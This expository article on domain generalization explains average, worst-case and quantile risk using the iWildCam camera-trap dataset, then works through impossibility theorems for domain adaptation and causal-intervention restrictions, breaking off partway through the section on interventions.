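# Worst-Case and High-Probability Guarantees in Domain Generalization

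## Domains, risk, and three standards of performance

Domain generalization is the machine learning problem of training a predictor on data from several sources so that it also works on sources absent from the training data. A hospital group may have labeled tissue slides from three hospitals and want a tumor detector for a fourth. An ecologist may have labeled photographs from a few hundred cameras and want to identify animals at cameras installed next year. The new source resembles the old ones but differs from them in ways nobody has yet recorded, and an ordinary predictor often loses accuracy on it. Blanchard, Lee and Scott first stated the problem formally in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011). The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) credits the name to Muandet and colleagues, whose *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature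 Representation* (2013) describes the task as prediction on domains that are not available during training.

### Domains and distribution shift

A domain is a data source with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, meaning how often each input occurs with each label at that source. Some researchers call a domain an "environment" or a "task", as Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues note in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017), a longer version of the 2011 paper.

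The running example is iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when they sense heat or motion. The input is a photograph, the label is the species in it (or "empty", the right answer for about a third of the photographs), and each camera is a domain. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prepared a version for *WILDS*, their benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. This version has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras in several countries, with 182 possible labels. The cameras differ in lighting, color, angle, background and vegetation, and also in which animals walk past. The number of photographs per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194.

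Distribution shift means that a predictor's test data come from a different distribution than its training data. A joint distribution consists of the distribution of inputs and the distribution of labels given an input, and either can change. If only the distribution of inputs changes, the shift is a covariate shift. New vegetation in the background of photographs is an example, provided that the same photograph would still have the same label. The distribution of labels given an input changes when the same photograph is likely to show different animals in different places. If a night photograph shows only a blurred animal with hooves, the animal may well be an impala in southern Africa but is far more likely to be a peccary in Central America. Blanchard and colleagues allowed both parts to change from one domain to the next.

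A training domain supplies labeled data for training, and a test domain supplies data for evaluating the finished predictor. In domain generalization, no domain serves as both. Koh and colleagues randomly divided their cameras into 243 for training, 32 for tuning settings such as the learning rate, and 48 for the final test. They also set aside photographs that the training cameras took on other days. A model with ordinary training does markedly worse on photographs from unfamiliar cameras than on these new photographs from familiar ones.

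One likely reason is that a model can learn to recognize the place along with the animal. If ocelots appear mostly in front of one particular tree, the tree becomes a good predictor of ocelots, and a model that relies on it can still score well on other photographs from the same camera. Most earlier systems for labeling camera-trap photographs used the same camera locations for training and testing, according to *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019). The organizers of the following year's competition split their data by location to keep models from scoring well this way, with 441 locations for training and 111 others for testing, according to *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020).

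### What the learner may see

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so every additional example is informative about the distribution on which the predictor will be used. In domain generalization, the number of examples in each domain and the number of domains matter separately. A million photographs from one camera give a very good estimate of that camera's distribution but little information about how much cameras vary.

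Domain adaptation is easier because the learner also has some data from the test domain, usually without labels. The table below compares these settings and multi-task learning, which aims to improve performance on the training domains. The table partly follows a comparison in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021).

| Setting | Data for training | Where the predictor has to work |
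|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | Labeled data from one domain | The same domain |
| Multi-task learning | Labeled data from several domains | The same domains |
| Domain adaptation | Labeled data from several domains, plus unlabeled data from the test domain | That test domain |
| Domain generalization | Labeled data from several domains | A domain absent from training |

Training on unlabeled data counts as domain adaptation, rather than domain generalization, only if the data comes from the test domain. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) provides examples of both. It adds 819,120 unlabeled photographs from 3,215 further cameras to iWildCam, but none of these cameras is in the test set, so a model that trains on the photographs is still tested on 48 cameras it has never seen. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue images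 from five hospitals, it provides 600,030 unlabeled images from the test hospital, so a model that trains on them is doing domain adaptation.

In the field's founding paper, Blanchard and colleagues wanted to automate the sorting of cells in blood samples, where each patient is a domain and the laboratory measures thousands of a patient's cells before anyone labels one. Their predictor therefore takes two inputs, the cell to be labeled and the patient's whole unlabeled sample. It uses the new patient's data when making predictions, but not during training. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places this approach, called marginal transfer learning, between domain generalization and domain adaptation. In the formulas below, the predictor sees only the single input it has to label.

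### Risk, and how to summarize many risks

Write $e$ for a domain, $P_e$ for its joint distribution, $f$ for a predictor and $\ell$ for a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The risk of $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk at that camera is the error rate over its whole distribution of photographs. The error rate on a finite batch only estimates this risk. If a camera has just one photograph, the estimate is either 0 or 1 and is nearly useless.

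A predictor has one risk for each domain. To compare predictors, we need a rule that turns each predictor's list of risks into a single number, and the choice of rule matters a great deal.

The oldest rule in this literature is the average. Blanchard and colleagues assumed a meta-distribution $Q$, a probability distribution over domains, and a process in two stages: nature first draws a domain from $Q$ and then draws examples from that domain. (Blanchard and colleagues later credited this model to earlier work by Baxter.) Training and test domains are draws from the same $Q$, which is what connects them. Without the extra input for the unlabeled sample, the average-case objective is

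$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\big[R^e(f)\big].$$

The assumption is fairly natural in iWildCam because the cameras were assigned at random. It is less natural in Camelyon17, where Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive.

This average gives each draw of a domain the same weight, however many examples the domain supplies. The more common practice, empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data, which gives larger domains more weight. If one camera has 900 photographs and an error rate of 0.10, and another has 100 photographs and an error rate of 0.80, the pooled error is 0.17, while the average over the two cameras is 0.45. Blanchard and colleagues avoided this unequal weighting by averaging the loss within each training domain, then across domains.

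The worst-case objective replaces the average with a maximum:

$$\min_{f}\; \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\; R^e(f).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the uncertainty set, the domains for which the guarantee is meant to hold. Some papers, such as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), use a supremum instead to cover infinite sets in which the risks approach an upper bound that no single domain reaches. The objective contains no meta-distribution, so a very rare domain counts as much as a common one. The objective therefore depends on which domains $\mathcal{E}$ includes, and the learner has data from only a few of them.

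In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) argue that a predictor that does well on average can still do badly on a large share of domains, and that a predictor built for the worst case tends to be too conservative because it gives up ordinary performance to guard against unlikely outcomes. They propose minimizing a quantile of the risk across domains instead. At level 0.9, for example, this quantile is the smallest number that the predictor's risk stays at or below in at least 90 percent of domains, weighted by their probability under the meta-distribution.

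Researchers were already using quantiles for evaluation. One of the WILDS datasets consists of Amazon product reviews, with each reviewer treated as a domain. The task is to predict the number of stars from the text. Koh and colleagues scored models on this dataset by the tenth percentile of accuracy across reviewers, which corresponds to the 0.9-quantile of the error rate. A model with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 71.9 percent and a tenth-percentile accuracy of 53.8 percent, meaning that its accuracy was at or below 53.8 percent for about one reviewer in ten.

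### A worked example

Suppose there are five domains, all equally likely, and two predictors with the following risks.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Domain 2 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Domain 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Domain 4 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Domain 5 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.8-quantile | 0.25 | 0.41 |

A has the lower mean risk, but B has a much lower maximum risk. The 0.8-quantile is the smallest number that is at least as large as four of the five risks. It is 0.25 for A and 0.41 for B, so A is better by that standard. Which predictor to choose depends on the application. An ecologist who wants rough counts over a whole network of cameras, and who can check a bad camera by hand, has good reason to choose A. If the domains are hospitals, the fifth hospital and its patients would have good reason to prefer B, because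 A's error rate there is 0.80, which is worse than random guessing if the task has only two possible labels.

B also illustrates the complaint about conservatism. Its risk is at least 0.16 higher than A's in four of the five domains, but it protects against failure in the fifth. Whether B is the better choice depends on how often domains like the fifth occur and how much harm a failure does, neither of which can be determined from the risks alone.

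The 0.8-quantile does not depend on how high the risk is in the worst fifth of domains. If A's risk in domain 5 rises from 0.80 to 1.00, so that every prediction there is wrong, the mean rises to 0.34 and the maximum to 1.00, but the 0.8-quantile stays at 0.25. With so few domains, a small change in the level can also reverse the ranking. At any level above 0.8, the quantile must be at least as high as the risk in all five domains, so it equals the maximum and B becomes the better choice.

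The failure in domain 5 does raise the mean, but good results elsewhere offset it. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, give a starker case: a predictor with an average error of 0.25 can have no errors on three quarters of the domains and be wrong every time on the remaining quarter. Suppose a second predictor has an error of 0.30 on every domain. The first predictor has the lower mean error, but the second has the lower maximum and the lower 0.8-quantile. The first predictor's 0.8-quantile is 1, because the domains without errors make up only 75 percent of the total, short of the required 80 percent. The quantile therefore agrees with the maximum here, although it agreed with the mean in the five-domain example.

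The average risk limits the share of domains that can have high risk. Suppose that a share $s$ of the domains have risk $t$ or more. These domains contribute at least $s \times t$ to the average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero, so an average of $m$ implies that $s$ is at most $m/t$ (Markov's inequality). An average error of 0.25 therefore allows an error rate of 1 on up to a quarter of the domains, or an error rate of 0.5 on up to half of them. An average of 0.01 allows complete failure on at most one domain in a hundred. The average must therefore be very low to give real assurance about most domains. Dwork and colleagues similarly qualify their own example, noting that the gap between low average error and low error on all domains can be substantial when the tolerated error is not very close to zero.

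How useful the average is also depends on who bears the errors. An average over many cameras describes the results quite well for the owner of the whole network. But a park ranger with one camera has only one domain, and if the predictor fails there, it will keep failing for as long as the camera stays in place.

All of these comparisons treat the risks as known, but in practice a learner can estimate them only for domains with labeled data. If the five rows of the table are training cameras, someone has already collected photographs and labeled the animals at each one. At a sixth camera that nobody has sampled, predictor B's risk might be 0.40, in line with the others, or it might be 0.95. The five known risks do not rule out either value without some assumption about how the sixth camera relates to the other five.

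## Why no learner can succeed on every test distribution

If an unseen camera can have any joint distribution of photographs and labels, for every deterministic predictor there is a possible camera at which it is always wrong.

### The label-flip argument

Suppose there are two labels, 0 for "empty" and 1 for "animal", and let $f$ be a deterministic predictor, meaning that it always gives the same label to the same input. For any input $x$, we can construct a domain in which $x$ is the only input and its label is always the opposite of $f(x)$. There $f$ is wrong on every example, so its risk is 1. The same construction works for every deterministic predictor, including one trained on unlimited data from a thousand domains.

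Guessing at random improves the guarantee. If a predictor gives $x$ the label 1 with probability $p$, its risk is $1-p$ in the domain where $x$ always has label 1, and $p$ in the domain where $x$ always has label 0. The larger of these two numbers is at least 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only if $p$ is 1/2. A coin flip for every input has risk 1/2 in every domain, so

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{e}\;R^e(f)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

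when the maximum covers all possible domains and the minimum includes random predictors. The best guarantee over all test distributions therefore comes from ignoring the photograph. With $k$ labels, a uniform random guess has an error rate of $1-1/k$, and no predictor can guarantee less, because every predictor gives at least one label a probability of $1/k$ or lower. For the 182 labels of iWildCam, the best possible guarantee is an error rate of 99.5 percent.

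A domain with only one photograph is artificial, but the argument does not need it. Take any distribution of inputs, such as that of a real camera, and consider a labeling rule $g$ and the opposite rule $\bar g$. Wherever $f$ is right under one rule, it is wrong under the other, so

$$R^{g}(f)+R^{\bar g}(f)=1,$$

and at least one of the two risks is 1/2 or more. Realistic photographs alone therefore do not rescue the guarantee. It also needs some restriction on how the labels relate to the photographs. Most of the proofs below rest on this identity.

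The no-free-lunch theorem of ordinary learning theory is closely related. *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, Urner's doctoral thesis (2013), states the underlying principle that any guarantee of success requires prior knowledge about the task. In a simple version, there are $N$ equally likely inputs, a separate coin flip decides the label of each, and the learner sees the labels of at most $m$ of them. On the other inputs, any prediction is right with probability 1/2, so the expected error is at least $(1-m/N)/2$. With a million inputs and a thousand labeled examples, this bound is 0.4995. Since the expected error is an average over all labelings, every learner has at least this much error on some labeling.

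When the training and test data come from the same distribution, labels that the learner has seen remain correct at test time, so the error falls as the sample grows. Assuming that the true labeling rule belongs to a small known class can also make learning easy. Neither a larger sample nor this assumption is enough when the test domain is arbitrary, because the labels may be reversed even on photographs from the training set.

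### Two meanings of "impossible"

Eastwood and colleagues call the worst-case problem impossible to solve without restrictions on how domains may differ. Researchers use "impossible" for two different failures, which need different remedies.

An existence failure occurs when no predictor has a low worst-case risk over the uncertainty set. Suppose the set includes two cameras where 40 percent of the photographs show the blurred, hooved animal described earlier. The animal is always an impala at one camera and always a peccary at the other, and the photographs contain nothing that distinguishes the two. On these photographs, a predictor's error rates at the two cameras add up to at least 1, so its overall risk is at least 0.20 at one of them. Neither more data nor labels from both cameras would help if a single predictor must serve both and its only input is the photograph. Adding the camera's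 location as an input would solve the problem.

An identification failure occurs when a good predictor exists but the training data are not enough to identify it. In the ocelot example, suppose every ocelot in the training photographs, and no other animal, stands in front of the same kind of tree. A predictor that relies on the tree and one that relies on the animal's coat then make the same predictions on all the training data. At a new camera with no such tree, the tree-based predictor misses every ocelot, while the coat-based one may work perfectly. A few labeled photographs from the new camera would be enough to tell which predictor to use.

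The two failures are connected through the union of uncertainty sets. Suppose $\mathcal{E}_1$ and $\mathcal{E}_2$ are both compatible with the training data, and each has a good predictor, but no predictor is good for both. A learner that cannot determine which set applies must then choose a predictor for their union, where no good one exists. Evidence or an assumption that rules out one of the sets removes this difficulty. If no predictor is good even for $\mathcal{E}_1$ alone, the only options are to shrink that set, give the predictor more inputs, or accept a higher risk.

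Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, also distinguish whether a predictor that generalizes exists from whether it can be learned. Their standard is stricter because they require a single predictor to achieve the lowest possible risk in every domain. To ensure that such a predictor exists, they assume that different underlying causes that can produce the same input also give the same label probabilities. The impala and the peccary violate this assumption. To make the predictor learnable, they also assume that the training domains together cover every value of the features that cause the label.

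### A bound for similar domains

The label-flip argument shows that when all domains are allowed, any learner fails on some test domain. A smaller uncertainty set can exclude such domains, and an obvious restriction is to require that the test domain be similar to the training domain. The talk *No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Transfer Learning* (2010) posed the question of which notions of similarity are strong enough to give a meaningful error bound.

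The best-known answer comes from the theory of domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, set out the first version in 2006, and Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, developed it further. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of predictors from which the learner chooses, such as all linear classifiers. For two labels and every $f$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

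$$R^{\text{test}}(f)\;\le\;R^{\text{train}}(f)+d+\lambda .$$

Here $R^{\text{train}}(f)$ is the risk over the whole training domain, and the other two terms measure how the domains differ.

The divergence $d$ compares the inputs. Any two predictors in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some region of inputs, and this region has one probability in the training domain and another in the test domain. The divergence is the largest gap between these two probabilities over all pairs of predictors:

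$$d=\sup_{f,f'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|P_{\text{test}}\big(f(X)\neq f'(X)\big)-P_{\text{train}}\big(f(X)\neq f'(X)\big)\Big| .$$

(The 2010 paper defines the divergence as twice this quantity and halves it in the bound.) Differences between the domains count only if they affect at least one such region. A learner can estimate $d$ from unlabeled data if $\mathcal{H}$ has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures a class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination.

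The joint error $\lambda$ concerns the labels. It is the lowest sum of training risk and test risk that any single predictor in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves:

$$\lambda=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\big[R^{\text{train}}(f)+R^{\text{test}}(f)\big].$$

If $\lambda$ is small, at least one predictor in the class has low error in both domains. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the test domain, so a learner without those labels has to assume that $\lambda$ is small.

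The proof also shows why both terms appear. Let $f^*$ be a predictor that achieves the joint error $\lambda$. Whenever $f$ is wrong on a test example, either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$R^{\text{test}}(f)\le R^{\text{test}}(f^*)+P_{\text{test}}(f\neq f^*).$$

By the definition of $d$, the probability that $f$ and $f^*$ disagree in the test domain is at most $P_{\text{train}}(f\neq f^*)+d$. When they disagree on a training example, at least one of them is wrong, so $P_{\text{train}}(f\neq f^*)$ is at most $R^{\text{train}}(f)+R^{\text{train}}(f^*)$. Combining the inequalities gives the bound.

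For example, with a training risk of 0.05, a divergence of 0.10 and a joint error of 0.04, the test risk is at most 0.19. When $d$ or $\lambda$ is close to 1, the bound is not useful, because an error rate can never exceed 1. A bound this large is compatible with any test risk, including zero, so it does not show that learning must fail, although papers sometimes cite it as if it did.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives two examples of this. Both use threshold predictors on the interval from 0 to 1, which label inputs below a cutoff 1 and the rest 0. With one choice of numbers, the training inputs are spread evenly over the whole interval, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The best threshold for these data is 0.7, with a training risk of 0.1. The test inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, so the divergence is 0.9.

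The training data and the unlabeled test data are the same whether every test label is 0 or every test label is 1. In the first case, the joint error is 0.1 and the bound is 1.1, but the threshold at 0.7 makes no errors on the test domain. In the second case, the bound is 1.2 and the same threshold misclassifies every test point.

The same pair of examples shows how reweighting can fail. This popular technique gives more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. Here it concentrates the weight on training examples between 0.9 and 1, which have label 1, so the resulting predictor gives label 1 to all test inputs. That predictor is always right if the test labels are 1 and always wrong if they are 0, and the learner cannot tell which case it is in.

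### Why covariate shift is not enough

An impossibility result has to show that every learner fails. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved two such results about three assumptions: the divergence is small, the joint error is small, and the shift is a covariate shift, meaning that each input has the same label probabilities in both domains. The bound already shows that a small divergence and a small joint error are sufficient together. The open question was whether covariate shift, which many methods rely on, could replace either one.

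The construction against covariate shift plus a small divergence goes as follows, with 2,000 points on a line as a concrete case.

1. Number the points from 0 to 1,999. In the training domain only the odd-numbered points occur, all equally often and all with label 0.
2. In the test domain only the even-numbered points occur, all equally often. The learner receives as many of them as it likes, but without labels.
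3. The learner uses threshold predictors. Two thresholds disagree on a run of consecutive points, and any such run contains nearly the same number of odd and even points, with a difference of at most one. The divergence is therefore only 1/1,000.
4. The test labels are either all 0 or all 1. No point occurs in both domains, so both possibilities are consistent with covariate shift.
5. The learner's data are the same under both possibilities, so its choice of predictor cannot depend on which one is true. By the identity above, the predictor's two possible test risks add up to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

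Whatever data set the learner receives, its risk is at least 1/2 under at least one of the two labelings. The formal theorem therefore states that, for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a labeling under which the risk is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. It covers any class of predictors whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

This is an identification failure. A perfect predictor exists in each case, since it only has to give the same label to everything. The joint error is 0 if the test labels are all 0, and 0.999 if they are all 1. Guessing 0 because each even point lies between odd points with label 0 requires a further assumption, that nearby inputs tend to have the same label. Neither covariate shift nor a small divergence includes this assumption.

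The second construction keeps the joint error small and lets the divergence grow. It starts from the earlier interval example, where training inputs between 0.7 and 0.9 have label 0 and all others have label 1. All the test inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, where they now alternate with training inputs, as the odd and even numbers did. The test labels are again either all 0 or all 1.

If the test labels are all 1, a predictor that always gives label 1 has no test errors and a training risk of 0.2. If they are all 0, the threshold at 0.7 has no test errors and a training risk of 0.1. Either way, some predictor does well on both the training and test distributions. But the two candidates disagree on every test input, and a learner cannot tell from the data which is right. A learner that picks the candidate with the lower training risk fails whenever the test labels are all 1.

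| Assumptions | Enough for a guarantee? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small divergence and small joint error | Yes | The bound limits the test risk |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No | The test labels can be all 0 or all 1 on points absent from training |
| Covariate shift and small joint error | No | Two predictors suit the training data and disagree on the whole test domain |

Covariate shift is thus unnecessary when the other two assumptions hold and insufficient when either is missing.

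### A lower bound for domains that overlap

In both constructions the test inputs never occur in the training domain, which makes covariate shift an empty condition. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that one can give every missing input a very small probability without changing the result. If that probability is low enough for the sample size, the training data will almost certainly contain none of these inputs. A critic could still reasonably answer that learning should fail when the training data lack the inputs that matter. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) notes that guarantees under covariate shift also require either that the two domains' inputs overlap or that the labeling function has a known parametric form.

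Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that overlap does not settle the matter either, unless the samples are enormous. Urner's thesis gives the theorem with its full proof. The assumptions are very generous to the learner:

- The number $N$ of possible inputs is finite.
- Covariate shift holds, and each input has one fixed label in both domains.
- Every input is at least half as probable in the training domain as in the test domain, so the training domain neglects no part of the test domain.
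- The test labels are either all 0 or all 1, and the learner has this information. A single labeled test example would therefore be enough to predict perfectly.
- The divergence is 0 for the class that contains only the two constant predictors.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerated test risk and $1-\delta$ the required confidence, with $\varepsilon+\delta<1/2$. If the learner has $s$ labeled training examples and $t$ unlabeled test examples, no algorithm can meet this requirement on all such problems when

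$$s+t\;<\;\min\Big\{\sqrt{N\ln 2},\;\sqrt{N\ln\tfrac{1}{2(\varepsilon+\delta)}}\Big\}-1 .$$

The slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) give a slightly different constant, but the required sample still grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. There are $2^{100}$ possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, so for a tolerated risk of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.9, the theorem rules out success with fewer than about 900 trillion examples.

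The proof uses the birthday paradox. It splits the inputs at random into two halves and labels one half 1 and the other 0. The training domain contains all the inputs with equal probability, while the test domain contains only one half. The learner can tell which half it is only if a test input also appears among its labeled training examples, because the two halves otherwise look alike.

In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. In general, repeats become likely once the sample size reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. With a smaller sample, the learner will probably find no match and can only guess.

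This result is narrower than the constructions with odd and even points, where the learner fails even with unlimited data. Here a learner with a label for every input could look up the answers. Ben-David's slides also show that if every input is at least half as probable in training as in testing, a predictor's test risk is at most twice its training risk. So a learner that has a small class with a perfect predictor for the training domain can succeed from training data alone. In the lower bound, the learner has such a class only for the test domain, and the labels over the training domain follow no pattern it could exploit.

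Similar images often have the same label in practice, so Urner's thesis includes a version of the lower bound for inputs in a $d$-dimensional unit cube, where two inputs with different labels must lie at least $1/L$ apart. This version replaces $N$ with $(L+1)^d$. For $L=9$ and 20 dimensions, at the same risk and confidence as before, the bound exceeds eight billion examples. This smoothness condition therefore helps a great deal only when there are few dimensions.

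### From domain adaptation to domain generalization

All these theorems concern learners with unlabeled data from the test domain. They cover every algorithm that receives such data, including those that ignore it, which Urner calls "conservative". They therefore also apply to domain generalization, where the learner has no data from the test domain. Positive results do not carry over in this way, since an algorithm may succeed only because of the unlabeled data.

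The random-halves problem shows how much harder domain generalization can be than learning with unlabeled test data. With such data, a few times $\sqrt{N}$ labeled examples and about as many unlabeled ones are enough, because one match between them reveals the label of the entire test domain. Without it, the learner must choose a predictor that works for both halves. The halves are equal in size and make up the training domain, so the average of the two possible test risks equals the training risk. The learner can do little better than guess at random on inputs whose labels it has not seen, so it must have seen the labels of about 80 percent of all inputs to reduce the risk to 0.1 on both halves. For the ten-by-ten images, that takes around $10^{30}$ labeled examples, compared with a few quadrillion examples in total when unlabeled test data is available.

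In some problems, no amount of training data can replace test data. *Domain adaptation* (2012) considers learners that must choose from a fixed class of classifiers, for instance because users need one that is fast or easy to interpret. Even assuming covariate shift and a limit on how much the input probabilities differ between domains, any such learner may need data from the test domain. The class may contain no classifier that is right on every input. Several may be equally good in the training domain while making mistakes on different inputs, and which one is best in the test domain depends on which inputs are common there. Unlabeled test data, such as photographs from a new camera, would provide this information, but in domain generalization the learner must choose a classifier without it.

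These theorems assume a single training domain, while domain generalization has the advantage of several. But several domains help only if they are informative about the test domain. In the example with odd and even points, adding a hundred training domains, each with its own distribution over the odd points, leaves the labels of the even points just as uncertain. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) observe in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* that most error bounds for learning from many related data sets improve with the number of examples per data set but not with the number of data sets.

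### The objection that nobody needs arbitrary shifts

An engineer may object that these worst-case test distributions do not arise in practice. Changing cameras does not reverse the labels of photographs, and data from a new hospital does not exclude exactly the inputs that occurred in training. People and animals regularly adapt to new surroundings, and trained models often work tolerably well at new sites.

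The objection is sound, but it does not contradict the theorems. Excluding a domain with reversed labels restricts the uncertainty set, and the theorems apply only to sets without that restriction. The remaining question is which restriction is justified. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) argues that guarantees are impossible without further assumptions, but that well-chosen assumptions can yield meaningful guarantees.

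Good assumptions are hard to choose. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues ask that an assumption be something an expert in the application can judge, be mathematically precise, and be strong enough to imply a guarantee. They suspected that very few assumptions in use met all three requirements.

Covariate shift assumes that the same photograph would have the same label at another camera. An ecologist can easily judge whether this holds, but the assumption is too weak to guarantee that a learner will succeed at the new camera. Assuming both a small divergence between the two cameras' image distributions and a small joint error is strong enough. The joint error is the lowest combined error that any neural network in a given class achieves at the two cameras, and an ecologist cannot judge it when one of the cameras is not yet in place.

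An alternative is to keep unlikely domains in the analysis but give them little weight. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) does this for covariate shift. It assumes a probability distribution over combinations of training domain, test domain and true classifier, and evaluates a learner by its overall performance in the test domain under that distribution. A camera with reversed labels then barely affects the result. But someone has to supply the distribution, and the guarantee is only as credible as the probabilities the distribution assigns to domains nobody has observed.

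Training data can rule out some restrictions. For example, if the same photograph has different labels at two training cameras, then the label is not fixed by the photograph alone. But the data cannot confirm that a restriction will also hold at the next camera. Vuong and colleagues similarly note that the conditions under which existing methods are sure to generalize cannot be verified from a limited number of training domains. The case for a restriction must therefore come partly from outside the data, such as from knowledge of how the cameras were chosen or what causes an animal to look the way it does.

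## Which restrictions make a worst-case guarantee possible

A restriction can specify which steps of the data-generating process may differ in a new domain and which stay the same. It can also limit the uncertainty set to distributions that are close to the training distributions or are combinations of them.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise, using one assignment per variable. An intervention replaces one or more of these assignments and leaves the others unchanged. Each intervention produces a new joint distribution, so a set of interventions defines an uncertainty set.

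Suppose ecologists want to predict how many animals a camera records in a week, $Y$, from the density of the vegetation around it, $X$. Rain, $H$, makes the vegetation denser and also brings animals out for other reasons, but nobody has recorded it. Rangers mow around the cameras on a schedule, $A$, that ignores the weather. A model of this situation is

$$X := g(A)+h_2(H,\varepsilon_X),\qquad Y := f(X)+h_1(H,\varepsilon_Y),$$

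where the $\varepsilon$ terms are independent noise. Rain is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the input and the label. The function $f$ is the causal predictor, because it contains only the effect of vegetation on animals.

An ordinary regression on the training data does better than $f$ in the training domain because dense vegetation there indicates rain, and the regression predicts more animals when vegetation is dense. If rangers at a new camera water the plants, dense vegetation no longer indicates rain, and the regression predicts too many animals.

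*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) analyzes models of this form with squared error as the loss. It allows interventions on $X$ and $A$, but the assignment for $Y$ and the distribution of $H$ must stay fixed. The model only has to generate the right training and test distributions, and it may be wrong about other causal relations.

Many models can generate the same training distribution. In their terminology, a training distribution admits distribution generalization to a set $\mathcal{I}$ of interventions if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a single predictor $f^*$ such that

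$$\sup_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\mathbb{E}_{M(i)}\big[(Y-f^*(X))^2\big]\;-\;\inf_{f'}\,\sup_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\mathbb{E}_{M(i)}\big[(Y-f'(X))^2\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

for every model $M$ in the assumed class that generates the training distribution. Here $M(i)$ is the model after intervention $i$. The definition treats the whole training distribution as known, so it corresponds to having unlimited data. It rules out an identification failure but allows an existence failure: if the best possible worst-case risk is high, a predictor that matches it still satisfies the definition.

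### A scale that the training data cannot reveal

Some restriction on the interventions is necessary even when every relation is linear. Christiansen and colleagues prove this with the assignments

$$H:=\sigma\varepsilon_H,\qquad X:=\gamma A+\varepsilon_X+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}H,\qquad Y:=\beta X+\varepsilon_Y+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}H .$$

Since $H/\sigma=\varepsilon_H$, the training data follow $X=\gamma A+\varepsilon_X+\varepsilon_H$ and $Y=\beta X+\varepsilon_Y+\varepsilon_H$. The scale $\sigma$ cancels, so models with different values of $\sigma$ generate identical training data.

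Now let an intervention set $X:=iH$ for some positive number $i$. Then $H=X/i$, and substituting this into the assignment for $Y$ gives

$$Y=\beta X+\varepsilon_Y+\frac{X}{i\sigma}=\Big(\beta+\frac{1}{i\sigma}\Big)X+\varepsilon_Y .$$

The best slope after the intervention is $\beta+1/(i\sigma)$, which depends on the number that the training data do not determine. If the noise terms have variance 1, a predictor with slope $b$ has risk $\big((\beta-b)i\sigma+1\big)^2+1$. The table gives this risk for $\beta=1$ and $i=1$.

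| Slope | $\sigma=0.1$ | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 1.98 | 1.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1 | 82 |
| 11 | 1 | 82 | 9,802 |

The best risk in each column is 1, but a different slope achieves it each time. The causal slope always has risk 2, twice the best. Every other slope has arbitrarily high risk for some values of $\sigma$.

The problem here is that the learner does not know the strength of the new link between rain and vegetation that the intervention creates. It can still find the causal predictor. The mowing schedule $A$ is independent of rain and affects animals only through vegetation, so dividing the covariance of $A$ and $Y$ by the covariance of $A$ and $X$ gives $\beta$, provided that mowing has some effect on vegetation. (Economists call $A$ an instrument.)

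### Interventions that allow a guarantee

Christiansen and colleagues identify two kinds of intervention that avoid this problem. A confounding-removing intervention makes $X$ independent of $H$, as when rangers set the vegetation density at random. A confounding-preserving intervention lets $H$ affect $X$ only through the original term $h_2(H,\varepsilon_X)$, as when fertilizer adds a fixed amount to the density everywhere. They call a set of interventions well-behaved if it contains at least one confounding-removing intervention or consists entirely of confounding-preserving ones.

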